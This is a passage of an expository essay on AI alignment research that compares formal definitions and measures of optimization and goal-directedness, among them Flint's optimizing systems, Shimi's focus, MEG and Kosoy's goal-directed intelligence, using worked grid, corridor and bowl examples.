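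The ball in the valley is robust to changes in its position and speed, but a cube in its place may not reach the bottom. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system now withstands many more kinds of change, but a small change to the robot's code could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint concludes that the cases between the ball and the robot form a continuous range and differ in how robust they are.

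His definition does exclude some systems. If someone moves one of several rolling billiard balls, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite given a small push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not return water that is already outside. Hubinger and colleagues also excluded the bottle cap, but their reason was that it performs no search.

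Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system without asking which part does the optimizing. A tree cut down at the base can grow a new trunk, but no single part of it optimizes the rest. He thinks it is also a mistake to ask whether a person's liver is optimizing their income, even though they couldn't earn anything without it. He compares such questions to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. On this approach, a policy for moving around a grid may form an optimizing system together with the grid, but the policy is not one by itself.

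Flint leaves open which part of the system is the agent. This avoids some confusing questions, but Kenton and colleagues object to it, and often we want to know about the policy. Flint does suggest looking at how easily a small physical change gives the system a different target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this would locate the agent, since a change to almost any part affects the outcome.

Even so, the size of the effect can be informative. Suppose a marble rests in a spherical bowl with a radius of 20 cm and a base 10 cm wide. Sliding a 2 mm coin under one edge of the base moves the marble's resting place by about 4 mm. By contrast, a slight turn of a thermostat's dial can change the temperature of a whole house by several degrees.

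### Pushes, basins and irrelevant switches

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed *The ground of optimization* and pointed out that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If a push leaves the system inside the basin, the system still evolves towards the target, because the basin is defined as the set of states that do so. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory.

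Her point holds if the configuration includes everything that affects what happens next. For the fixed sequence on the 5 by 5 grid, that means the number of steps already taken as well as the position, which is why the sequence reaches the corner from all 25 starting cells but can miss it after a push. The step count runs from 0 to 8, so there are 25 × 9 = 225 configurations, of which only 85 lead to the corner. A push that takes the agent out of these 85 takes it out of the basin, so no separate clause about perturbations is necessary. In practice, pushing the agent is a good way to discover that our description has left something out.

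Adding variables to the description creates another problem. A planner that reaches the corner from all 25 cells has a basin 25 times the size of its target. If we add ten on/off switches that have no effect on the planner, and it turns them all off on its first move, the basin grows to 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 configurations, while the target is still one configuration, the corner with every switch off. By the ratio of basin to target, the system is now a far more powerful optimizer, though reaching the corner is no harder. Observers may disagree about which adequate description is simplest, so requiring the simplest one may not solve the problem.

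Competence is less vulnerable because it is a proportion. If half of all trials succeed, adding irrelevant switches to the environment and testing every combination of their settings multiplies the successes and failures equally, so the success rate stays at 50%. But a report that a policy succeeded in 10,000 different environments may mean very little if most of the differences didn't affect the task.

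### Steering a class of environments

Kosoy mainly criticizes Flint's definition for omitting learning. An attractor belongs to one system, but an agent, in her view, can steer a whole class of environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She summarizes agency as optimization plus learning. She argues that if we spoke only of the dangers of optimization, we would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from the dangers of AI.

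Whether the marble meets this criterion depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose the lowest point of the 20 cm bowl is marked with a red spot while the bowl is level. The marble comes to rest on the spot, but if the bowl is tilted by 10 degrees, it stops about 3.5 cm away. It therefore fails the test if the outcome is reaching the spot. It passes if the outcome is reaching the bowl's lowest point, which it does at every angle until the tilt is so steep that it rolls out, with no information about the angle. Similarly, if someone moves the bowl across the table, the marble still ends at the bottom of the bowl, but no longer over its original place on the table.

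The marble therefore steers a whole class of environments towards "the lowest point". This description fits well because it more or less restates what gravity does. A wider class of bowls is a better test. If a bowl has a dent halfway up its side, a slow marble will settle there, although the bottom is only a few centimetres away. The marble would have to go uphill first to reach the bottom, and Flint's robot could make it do that.

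We can test for learning with a level corridor of nine cells. The agent starts in the middle, and there is food at either the left or the right end, but the agent can't see it from a distance. A policy that always goes left finds the food in only one of these two environments. A policy that goes left and turns round if the food isn't there finds it in both, after 4 steps if it is on the left and 12 if it is on the right. A ball that rolls left, bounces off the end wall and rolls back will also visit both ends, so finding the food in both environments isn't yet evidence of learning.

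Suppose the agent runs the corridor ten times, and the food is always on the right. The bouncing ball travels 12 cells each time, or 120 in all. An agent that remembers where it found the food needs 12 steps on the first run and 4 on each of the others, a total of 48. This improvement with experience distinguishes the learner from the ball, even though both succeed in every environment.

A thermostat is harder to classify than a marble. If its heater can keep a room up to 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, a thermostat set to 20°C holds the room at that temperature on any day between −5°C and 20°C, without a weather forecast. It therefore steers a class of environments in the same limited sense as the marble, and it does this by measuring the temperature. But it doesn't learn, so it failed the test with the rewired heater that Kenton and colleagues described.

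A controller that did learn would be easy to build. It could leave the heater on for ten minutes and off for ten minutes, note which brought the room closer to 20°C, and act accordingly. This controller would work with either wiring, so it would satisfy Kosoy's criterion for that small class of environments and pass the rewiring test. Yet it might need only a few more lines of code than an ordinary thermostat. Anyone who thinks a thermostat is too simple to have a goal will probably think the same of this controller.

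### What remains disputed

There is still no agreement on whether the marble and the thermostat count as optimizers. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, states that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition. The page tends to accept attractors as optimizers but treats agents as the more interesting class. On this view the marble is no longer a counterexample, but only because the question has changed from what an optimizer is to what an agent is.

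Other writers reserve agency for systems that do more than correct an error. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI count even thermostats as agents, but its own conception of an agent is closer to a robot taxi that uses a model of the city to compare routes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes the thermostat, because a thermostat only compares the current temperature with a set value and does not weigh what the difference means in the situation. Both proposals depend partly on how a system works inside, so under either one, a system could count as an agent while another that behaves identically does not.

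*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes a more radical view: there is no single correct verdict, because whether a system is an agent depends on the choice of reference frame. The frame specifies the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without such a choice, we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

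The tilted bowl supports part of this view, since the marble passes or fails depending on whether the tester names the lowest point or the red spot as the outcome. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far if some frames are more useful than others. They mention that a frame could be chosen by how well it predicts or explains behaviour. The slope and friction are enough to predict the marble's whole path and resting place, so attributing a goal to it adds no information. The position of the target ship, however, may be the most convenient guide to where a homing torpedo will turn next, even for the engineer who designed its circuits.

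## Focus as closeness to policies trained for the goal

Failure to reach a goal is weak evidence that a system does not have it. For example, knowing where the target ship is helps us predict where a torpedo will turn, even if the torpedo is too slow to catch the ship. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, makes this point with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. People naturally describe AlphaGo as aiming to win. It consistently loses to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would be odd to conclude that it stops aiming to win when it plays a better opponent. Similarly, a weak human player loses most games but seems to want to win as much as a strong one.

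Shimi accepts that some competence may be necessary, because if someone plays badly enough we might doubt that they are trying to win. He proposes focus as a measure of how much a system is trying to reach a goal, whether or not it succeeds. He published the proposal in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, a series he wrote with Collman and colleagues. The series introduction describes the essays as not fully polished and as the views of their individual authors. Some of the most useful objections came from other members of the group.

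### How to calculate focus

A system, for this purpose, is a function from states or histories to actions, and a goal is a set of states. The calculation has four steps:

1. Define a reward of 1 for every state in the goal and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce with this reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward. The collection includes policies from the middle of training as well as finished ones.
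3. Choose a distance between policies. For policies that always take the same action in the same state, Shimi suggests the Hamming distance, which counts the states where two policies choose different actions.
4. Measure the distance between the system's policy and the collection. Focus is inversely proportional to this distance.

The collection includes half-trained policies so that weak players can also score high on focus. If it contained only perfect players, focus would be another measure of how well a system plays. AlphaGo's training included reinforcement learning with a reward for winning, so its policy is in the collection and its focus on winning is as high as possible, whoever the opponent is.

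Shimi doesn't say how to measure the distance from a policy to a collection, but the distance to the nearest member fits his explanation best. If focus is "inversely proportional" to this distance, it is infinite for any policy inside the collection. Elsewhere, he describes focus as the proportion of a system's actions that fit the goal. If we divide the Hamming distance by the number of states, this proportion is 1 minus the result. The examples below use this version.

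For policies that choose actions probabilistically, Shimi suggests a distance based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But the divergence is infinite if the system ever takes an action to which the trained policy gives zero probability.

### Two goals that differ in one state

Michele Campolo, a member of Shimi's group, replied with an example in which focus barely distinguishes two goals. The environment has N states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent to the next state and the other returns it to the first. One learner gets a reward of 1 in state k, and another gets the same reward in state k + 1.

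Suppose there are 100 states, with the first agent's reward in state 50 and the second's in state 51. When fully trained, each agent goes forward until it reaches its reward, then returns to the first state and starts again. If we place it beyond its reward, it also returns to the first state, since it has no other way back. The two policies therefore differ only in state 50, where the first agent turns back and the second goes forward. The Hamming distance between them is 0.01, so each agent has a focus of at least 0.99 on the other agent's goal. Campolo points out that the distance approaches 0 as the number of states grows.

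The outcomes differ much more. The first agent doesn't reach state 51 from any of the other 99 states, so its competence at the second agent's goal is 0%. The second agent passes through state 50 on the way to its own reward from all of the other 99 states, so its competence at the first agent's goal is 100%. Hamming distance is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this asymmetry.

Counting only the states an agent visits hardly helps. The first agent is in state 50 for one step in every 50, so weighting the states by its visits raises the distance only from 0.01 to 0.02.

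Campolo suggested that the example might not be a problem, since it could mean that the two goals are similar. But Shimi defines a goal as a set of states, without specifying which states resemble each other. State 50 could be the last plank of a pier and state 51 the water. Shimi answered that perhaps we cannot distinguish the two goals in terms of behaviour. That is true only if behaviour means a list of actions that all count equally. Anyone who watched both agents from the first state would see, after 50 steps, that one had entered state 51 and the other had not.

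Comparing actions can also exaggerate a difference. On the open 5 by 5 grid with the goal in the top-right corner, one agent might go right as far as it can and then up, while another goes up first and then right. Both take a shortest route from all 24 starting cells, but they choose different actions in the 16 cells where either move would bring them closer, so the distance between them is 16/24, or two thirds. Both have full focus if the collection includes every policy that training can produce. But if a tester trains only one policy, and it goes right first, the agent that goes up first will have a focus of one third.

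Alex Flint doubted that any distance between policies would match similarity of behaviour. He wrote that changing the sign of one important number in a neural network could turn purposeful behaviour into chaos. Shimi replied that he meant a distance between descriptions of behaviour, not between programs. This answers the neural network example, but Campolo's chain shows that a similar problem remains, because changing one entry in a list of actions can change where the agent ends up.

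### Which policies count as trained

Focus also depends on which policies are in the collection. Shimi himself noticed that if any amount of training were enough, even none, the collection would include every possible policy, since a learner can start from any policy. Every system would then have full focus on every goal. He therefore wanted a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state, or of every action in every state, at least once.

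A corridor of five cells, with the goal at the right-hand end, shows that this minimum may be too low. A policy goes either left or right in each of the other four cells, so there are 16 possible policies. Suppose the learner uses SARSA, which Shimi mentions as a possible choice. SARSA keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each cell. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus a discounted estimate for the next action.

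All the estimates start at 0. On its first run, the learner might wander until it has tried both actions in all four cells, finishing with the step into the goal. It has then updated every estimate at least once, but every update except the last left the estimate at 0. It has learned only to go right in the cell beside the goal. Its actions in the other three cells depend on how it breaks ties, so any of eight policies could result.

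All eight count as trained for the goal. One of them goes left in the first three cells, so it reaches the goal from only one of the four starting cells, yet it has full focus. This fits the spirit of the proposal, because a policy can be trained for a goal and still learn to reach it poorly. But the remaining eight policies each differ from a member of the collection only in the cell beside the goal, so their focus is 0.75. They include an agent that always goes left and never reaches the goal. No policy in this corridor has a focus below 0.75.

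Joe Collman, another member of the group, argued that the proposed minimum is also sometimes too strict. A learner that had visited every position in Go would already be extremely capable, so the collection would exclude half-trained players. Requiring only that each estimate has changed would be too lenient, because a neural network changes its estimates for many positions at once. Shimi agreed that the condition was unconvincing but had no replacement.

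Rohin Shah raised a different problem, about generalization. He regards the ability to cope with new situations as a key feature of goal-directedness, but if a learner stores its estimates in a table, as SARSA does in its simplest form, experience in one state has no effect on what it does in any other. Training the learner until it has visited every state avoids the need to generalize but makes the comparison unfair. Shah imagines wanting to eat sweet things and trying an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy that had already visited every state would avoid the fruit, so trying it lowers the person's focus on sweet things, even though it was a sensible thing for someone with that goal to do.

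Shimi called the example spot on, but replied that focus could still be very high if such mistakes are rare. How rare they are depends more on the person's surroundings than on the goal. Someone who moves to a country where most of the fruit is new to her will make many more mistakes, even though she likes sweet things as much as before.

He also hoped that including more learning methods would help, particularly those that learn a model of the environment and can use it in states they have not visited. Shah replied that using all possible methods would let in pathological ones. For example, a method could output one fixed policy whenever the goal is G and use ordinary reinforcement learning for every other goal. The fixed policy would then have full focus on G, whatever it did. Using only a few familiar methods would exclude such cases, but Shah thought that the policies those methods produced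 in 2020 were typically terrible at generalizing.

Shimi conceded that the main difficulty is to avoid generating every policy, and that reinforcement learning might not be the right way to define focus. He still believed that focus could be measured separately from competence, but wrote that he did not yet know how.

### Larger goals

If the goal includes every state, the reward is always 1 and all policies are equally good. Every system then has full focus on this goal, but we learn nothing from this about what the system is doing. Shimi claims more generally that adding states to a goal never lowers a system's focus on it. He therefore proposes to weight focus in inverse proportion to the goal's size, so that focus on a trivial goal counts for less. A small focus on a demanding goal could then be better evidence of goal-directedness than full focus on a trivial one.

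The general claim is not quite right. In the chain of 100 states, the agent whose reward is in state 51 has a focus of 1 on that state if only fully trained policies count. If state 2 is added to the goal, a policy trained for the larger goal can collect a reward on every second step by going back and forth between states 1 and 2. This policy turns back in all 47 states from 2 to 48, where the original agent goes forward, so the original agent's focus on the larger goal is only 0.53. Including half-trained policies might bring the figure back up, so whether the claim holds depends on which policies should be included, which is unsettled.

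The weighting deals with the goal that contains every state, but it doesn't help with Campolo's example, because both goals there contain exactly one state. It also favours narrow goals even when they are wrong. Suppose a robot heads for the nearest of four exits, and in the building where we test it the nearest exit is always the north one. "The north exit" and "any exit" explain its actions equally well, but the weighting favours "the north exit" by a factor of four. Blocking the north exit would reveal the mistake, because the robot would then head for another exit.

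### Collman's amendment

Collman objected to describing a system as maximally focused on many goals at once, and preferred to say that its actions are consistent with maximal focus on any one of them. Shimi didn't mind which wording people used, but Collman's example shows that the problem is not only one of wording. He does not want to describe a system devoted to fetching him bananas as maximally focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Yet whenever the system fetches bananas by the best route, it may be doing exactly what a policy trained for the combined goal would do.

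He therefore suggested defining a goal as a function that gives a set of target states for each environment, instead of one set of states in one fixed environment. He also suggested that a tester measure the distance, in each environment, between the system and policies trained in that environment. The largest of these distances determines the system's focus.

Suppose one of the environments has no bananas but has a chessboard on which the system could checkmate Collman in one move. A policy trained for "bananas or chess" plays the move. The system that only wants bananas has no reason to, so it is far from the trained policies in this environment, and its focus on the combined goal falls. Its focus on bananas alone does not fall, because the reward for bananas is 0 everywhere in this environment, so training with that reward does not rule out any policy.

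Shimi liked the idea but could not see how it solved the problem, because he thought the larger goal would still always have at least as much focus. The environment without bananas is a counterexample, because the system has less focus there on the larger goal, "bananas or chess", than on bananas. Shimi's weighting is still necessary for the goal that includes every state, since all policies are equally good for that goal in every environment.

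Shimi's original measure uses a single, unperturbed environment, so a policy with full focus in one maze might do anything in another. He acknowledged in his reply to Campolo that he had left out the effect of the environment altogether. Collman's version turns focus into a test under changed circumstances by comparing behaviour across a family of test environments, and its results depend on which environments the family contains.

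We can see the difference with an agent that always heads for the top-right corner of the 5 by 5 grid, going up first and then right. The table compares its focus on reaching the tile with that of an agent that heads for the same corner but goes right first. In each row, focus is the share of the 24 cells without the tile in which the agent's action lies on some shortest route to the tile, so it compares each agent with fully trained policies.

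| Position of the tile | Up first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-right corner | 1 | 1 |
| Top-left corner | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Bottom-right corner | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Bottom-left corner | 0 | 0 |

In the original environment, with the tile in the top-right corner, both agents have full focus on the tile. If the test family contains all four positions, the amendment gives both agents a focus of 0, which is correct because neither responds to the tile. An average over the four positions would give each agent 0.5.

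However, if the family contains only the top two positions, the amendment gives one agent 5/6 and the other 1/6, although both always finish in the top-right corner. Going up is a sensible start for both top corners. The amendment changes the number of environments but still compares actions, so the problem with Campolo's chain remains. Similarly, if the environment with the chessboard has 100 states and the system differs from the trained policies only in the state where it could give checkmate, its distance is 0.01 and its focus is still 0.99.

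Focus was introduced to allow for incompetence, but using the worst environment also makes it less tolerant of incompetence. An agent that successfully seeks the tile in 99 layouts but becomes hopelessly confused in one would score no better than an agent with no interest in the tile. The trained policies also have an advantage, because each has learned in the environment where it is compared with the system, while the system may be seeing that environment for the first time. Shah's unfamiliar fruit would then count against the system wherever it appeared. Testers could reduce this advantage by letting the system practise in each environment too, but they would then be testing how it learns rather than the policy it already has.

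### What became of the proposal

Nobody appears to have calculated focus for a trained system. Shimi described the full collection of policies as uncomputable and hoped that someone would find a good approximation or a mathematical description of it. Even an open 5 by 5 grid with a fixed tile has 4²⁴ policies, or about 281 trillion, that choose one of four moves in each of the other 24 cells. By contrast, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides algorithms for calculating its own measure, which starts from a utility function or a class of them.

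In a comment on *Focus*, Tan Zhi-Xuan described a more practical way to allow for failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent as a planner with a limited search budget, rather than comparing complete policies. The agent plans part of a route, follows it and plans again. In their experiments, they used this model to infer agents' goals accurately, even from runs that included failures and backtracking, and it outperformed a standard goal inference method. The model can also be used to distinguish an agent that searches badly from one that searches well but briefly. This approach is narrower than focus because it takes for granted that the agent is a planner and only identifies its most likely goal.

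In 2021 Shimi replaced his single number with four for each goal. By then he treated a goal as a function from environments to sets of states, as Collman had suggested. One number depends on how complex the goal is to describe, another measures efficiency, and a third measures competence across environments and starting points, with a deduction for goals that random movement would soon reach.

Only the fourth number resembles the original idea of focus. It compares the system's actions with those a trained policy would favour, taking into account how much worse the trained policy rates the system's choice. This improves on Hamming distance because a harmless difference counts for less than a harmful one. To exclude policies that have learned almost nothing, Shimi required the trained policy to do a certain number of times better than random movement, but he did not know what that number should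 be.

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, objected that the formulas were arbitrary. The fourth number, for example, divides the shortfall in value by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system's choice is worth 9, the result is 10%. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the result to 1%. Shimi accepted the criticism. In *traps of formalization in deconfusion*, he uses these formulas as an example of his tendency to rush into an ad hoc definition and then study the definition instead of the idea behind it.

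Shimi kept the idea behind focus. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), he argued that researchers should stop using perfect policies to represent systems with goals, and instead assume goal-directedness and some competence. AlphaGo and its successors are very good at Go without playing it perfectly, and the best possible strategy for a task may look quite different from a good one. Studying a danger that arises only with perfect policies may be a waste of time, because nobody is about to build one. Researchers who wait for perfect policies will also be too late to notice dangers that arise with competent ones. Shimi still suspected that goal-directedness has more to do with really trying to reach a goal than with reaching it. He proposed looking for what is common to policies that have a goal but are not very competent, such as an average chess player's.

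## Scores based on optimality and what they miss

Shimi wanted a measure that would not penalize a system for performing badly. Most formal measures do, because they rise as behaviour gets closer to maximizing some utility function, or becomes easier to predict by assuming the system maximizes one. These optimality-based scores are better developed than focus, and researchers have calculated some for trained policies. However, they usually describe behaviour in a single environment.

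### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict the system's behavior by assuming it has a goal.

They do not assume that an agent with a goal pursues it perfectly, so they compare the system with a range of model agents, from hopeless to perfect. For each level of expected utility that some policy could attain, the model is the most random policy that attains it. It therefore assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and the level of success. In step-by-step environments such as mazes, each model corresponds to one value of a number β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β increases it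 favours actions that lead to higher utility. The definition is then:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the model policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions in an episode. E is the average over episodes in which the real policy π chooses the actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

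A policy scores 0 on MEG if it acts at random or if the goal is something it cannot influence. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a constant, doesn't change the score, so MEG avoids the problem that Wentworth found in one of Shimi's formulas. It also avoids contrived goals that reward whatever the system does, as long as the tester considers only utility functions over outcomes, not over the system's own actions.

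A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than random, but use the unsigned version for simplicity.

### Noisier policies and larger goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the top-right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of moving the agent one square further up than its chosen action would.

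In one experiment, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested policies that acted at random for a fraction ε of the time. It calculated MEG for the environment's own reward. It also calculated MEG for an unknown utility function, using a neural network to search for the function that best predicted the policy.

| ε | Environment's reward | Unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
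| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to 0 as the policy becomes more random. The score for the environment's reward is already low at ε = 0.1, although an optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in another experiment. The low score is probably because the models make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose a lot of reward, while these policies act at random just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

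Suppose an agent faces two choices, each between two actions. The wrong action loses 1 point in one choice and 20 points in the other, and the agent gets each choice wrong 5% of the time. If we predicted the right action with 95% confidence in both choices, we would beat chance by 0.99 in total. MEG is only 0.56, because a value of β low enough to allow for the 20-point mistakes predicts nearly even odds for the 1-point choice. A low score may therefore mean that an agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern the models assume, even if the agent makes few mistakes.

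In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from one square to as many as four and tested an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares | Environment's reward | Unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They say the scores in the middle column fall because more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The slight rise from three squares to four does not fit this explanation. The score for the unknown utility function stays high because an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its route better. The robot that always left by the north exit raised the same problem.

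With a single goal square, the best utility function the search found using the network scored lower than the true reward, which shows that the search does not always find the best candidate. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the search's results as lower bounds.

### Comparing ways of sampling policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not start from a particular goal. They ask whether a policy looks more like the product of optimization than like a random choice, and describe three ways of generating policies:

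- *Uniform policy sampling* picks a random action for each state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* gives every state, or every transition between states, a random reward between −1 and 1, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states or transitions, leaving the others at or near 0.

A policy's score is the probability that one method produces it divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method does. For example, the first method could be uniform reward sampling and the second uniform policy sampling.

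Suppose an agent moves between two rooms and can stay or switch at every step. There are four policies, so uniform policy sampling produces each with probability 1/4. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Uniform reward sampling therefore produces "settle in room 1" half the time and "settle in room 2" half the time. Each of these policies scores 2. Always staying and always switching both score 0, because neither is optimal unless the rooms have the same reward.

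In larger environments there are too many reward functions to go through, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which of two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns probability p to the more goal-directed method, the score is p/(1 − p). For "settle in room 1", the correct p is 2/3, so the score is again 2.

The first experiment used 10,000 small generated environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Half were paired with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. The next most useful was how many other states a policy could reach from the ones it visited, and optimal policies could reach more. In less structured environments, however, 10,000 random reward functions led to almost as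 many different optimal policies, and none appeared more than three times, so optimal policies were hard to distinguish from random ones.

Another test used Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifier learned to distinguish policies trained with sparse rewards from those trained with dense ones, but further checks were inconclusive or failed. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each of several trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the ratings, but they stayed about the same. Changing the actions so that the taxi waited in the same states also made no difference. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifier was measuring something like how often a policy stays in the same state.

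Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. In some versions the training signal came from every token (a word or part of a word), and in others from only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity for one set of problems correctly ranked models trained on another set by how sparse their training signal was. Sparse training therefore has a recognizable effect on the model. But Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse training corresponds to goal-directedness, and did not check whether sparsely trained models pursued goals more persistently. They acknowledge that their classifiers might be detecting features of the fine-tuning process, and that it is difficult to find policies whose true degree of goal-directedness is known.

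### How complex a policy must be to do as well

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, uses the length of descriptions. The complexity K of a policy or a utility function is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a set of expectations about the environment such that, for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on average,

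K(π′) ≥ D + K(U) + g

D measures how far the expectations depart from a very broad default that covers every computable environment. The inequality means that the goal and the expectations have short descriptions, but any policy that does as well has a much longer one. For example, if the goal takes 100 bits, D is 50 and the shortest policy that does as well takes 1,000, then g is 850.

This definition also excludes contrived goals. If the utility function rewards whatever the policy does, describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is close to 0. For a fixed goal and fixed expectations, a policy with a higher g has a higher expected utility. If policy A did no better than policy B, every policy that did at least as well as B would also do at least as well as A, so the minimum complexity for A, and therefore its g, could not be greater than for B.

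A program that tries every possible plan is short, however long it takes to run, so optimal behaviour may seem to have a short description too. Kosoy first dealt with this by penalising computing time and memory as well as program length. She later concluded that penalising length alone also works, because no program can calculate the default expectations exactly.

Unlike the scores of MacDermott and colleagues and of Xu and Rivera, Kosoy's measure accounts for other environments by definition. The penalty D is infinite if the expectations rule out an environment that the default allows, so a policy can't get a high score by doing well in only one layout. But nobody can calculate the measure in practice because, as Xu and Rivera point out, it requires searching over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, the idealized computers that run the programs.

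The score g also seems to measure intelligence more than the presence of a goal. Since every policy does as well as itself, g can't be greater than the length of the policy's own program. A short program that heads for a tile on a grid therefore gets a low score even if it always reaches the tile.

### Why the original layout is not enough

In the original layout of the 5 by 5 grid, policies A, B and C all go right four times and then up four times. Any score that depends only on that behaviour is the same for all three. We can calculate the MEG score exactly if the goal is to be on the tile after eight moves. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them end on the tile. The best model gives those 70 equal probability, so each policy scores log(65,536/70) = 6.84.

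Xu and Rivera's ratio uses a policy's action in every state, including states the policy does not visit from the usual start. The ratio still can't distinguish B from C, because both can choose the same action in every cell while the tile is in the corner. Policy A does not fit the format of one action per state, because its action depends on how many steps it has taken.

With this goal, changing the start would not give the three policies different MEG scores either. A still ends its eight moves on the tile, so if B and C wait there once they arrive, all three are optimal from every start and have the same score. A's wasted moves would lower its score only if the goal also penalized delay.

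When the tile is moved to the top-left corner, 1,296 sequences succeed, so C scores log(65,536/1,296) = 3.92. A and B finish in the wrong corner and score only 0.02, which is above zero because the unsigned version of MEG gives credit for reliably missing the tile. Like MEG, competence separates C from A and B once the tester has moved the tile.

### A slow wanderer

An optimality-based score can also be low for an agent that succeeds everywhere. Suppose an agent on an open line moves towards its goal with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. It eventually arrives from any starting point, so without a time limit its competence is 100%. But from eight cells away it needs 40 steps on average, compared with 8 for an agent that goes straight there. If each step carries a penalty, the improvement over chance is 0.02 per step for the first agent and 0.69 for the direct one, or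 about 0.8 and 5.5 over a whole run.

The difference depends on the penalty for delay. In the closed corridor of nine cells, a random walker given 1,000 steps would fail to reach the end in fewer than one in a million runs. If the goal is only to arrive within 1,000 steps, almost any behaviour achieves it, and even an agent that goes straight there has a MEG close to 0. The tester therefore has to decide how much speed matters before the score can be meaningful, and a wanderer's low score may be due more to that decision than to how the wanderer behaves.

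### Should only efficiency count?

In 2021 Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness and distinguished two kinds of success. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can go in achieving its goal, such as winning at chess against a range of opponents. *Efficiency* is how fast it moves towards the goal, such as how few moves it needs to win. They concluded that a definition of goal-directedness should require only minimal accomplishment, but that efficiency should rise with goal-directedness. They drew this test from the literature and did not necessarily endorse it.

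*Focus* makes a similar argument about accomplishment, that a weak chess player is trying to win as much as a strong one. The argument about efficiency comes from Dennett's approach, which assumes a system does what is rational given its beliefs. The better this assumption predicts the system, the more directly the system should move towards its goal as it understands it. But the review also found wide agreement that goal-directed systems adapt to changes in their environment. The usual evidence of adaptation is that the system still reaches the goal after the change, which is a form of accomplishment. So it is hard to treat accomplishment as only a minimum requirement and still ask for adaptation to increase.

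The review itself includes a possible counterexample to the claim about efficiency, the *quantilizer* proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks actions by utility and chooses at random from the top x%, instead of choosing the best one. Taylor's aim was to achieve a goal without the side effects of pursuing it to extremes.

Suppose a quantilizer chooses among all 65,536 plans of eight moves on the 5 by 5 grid. The tile is in the top-left corner, four steps from the start. The quantilizer ranks plans that finish on the tile above those that don't, and ranks the successful plans by how soon they reach it. Only 60 plans reach the tile in four moves and also finish on it.

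| Share of plans it chooses from | Finishes on the tile | Also goes straight there |
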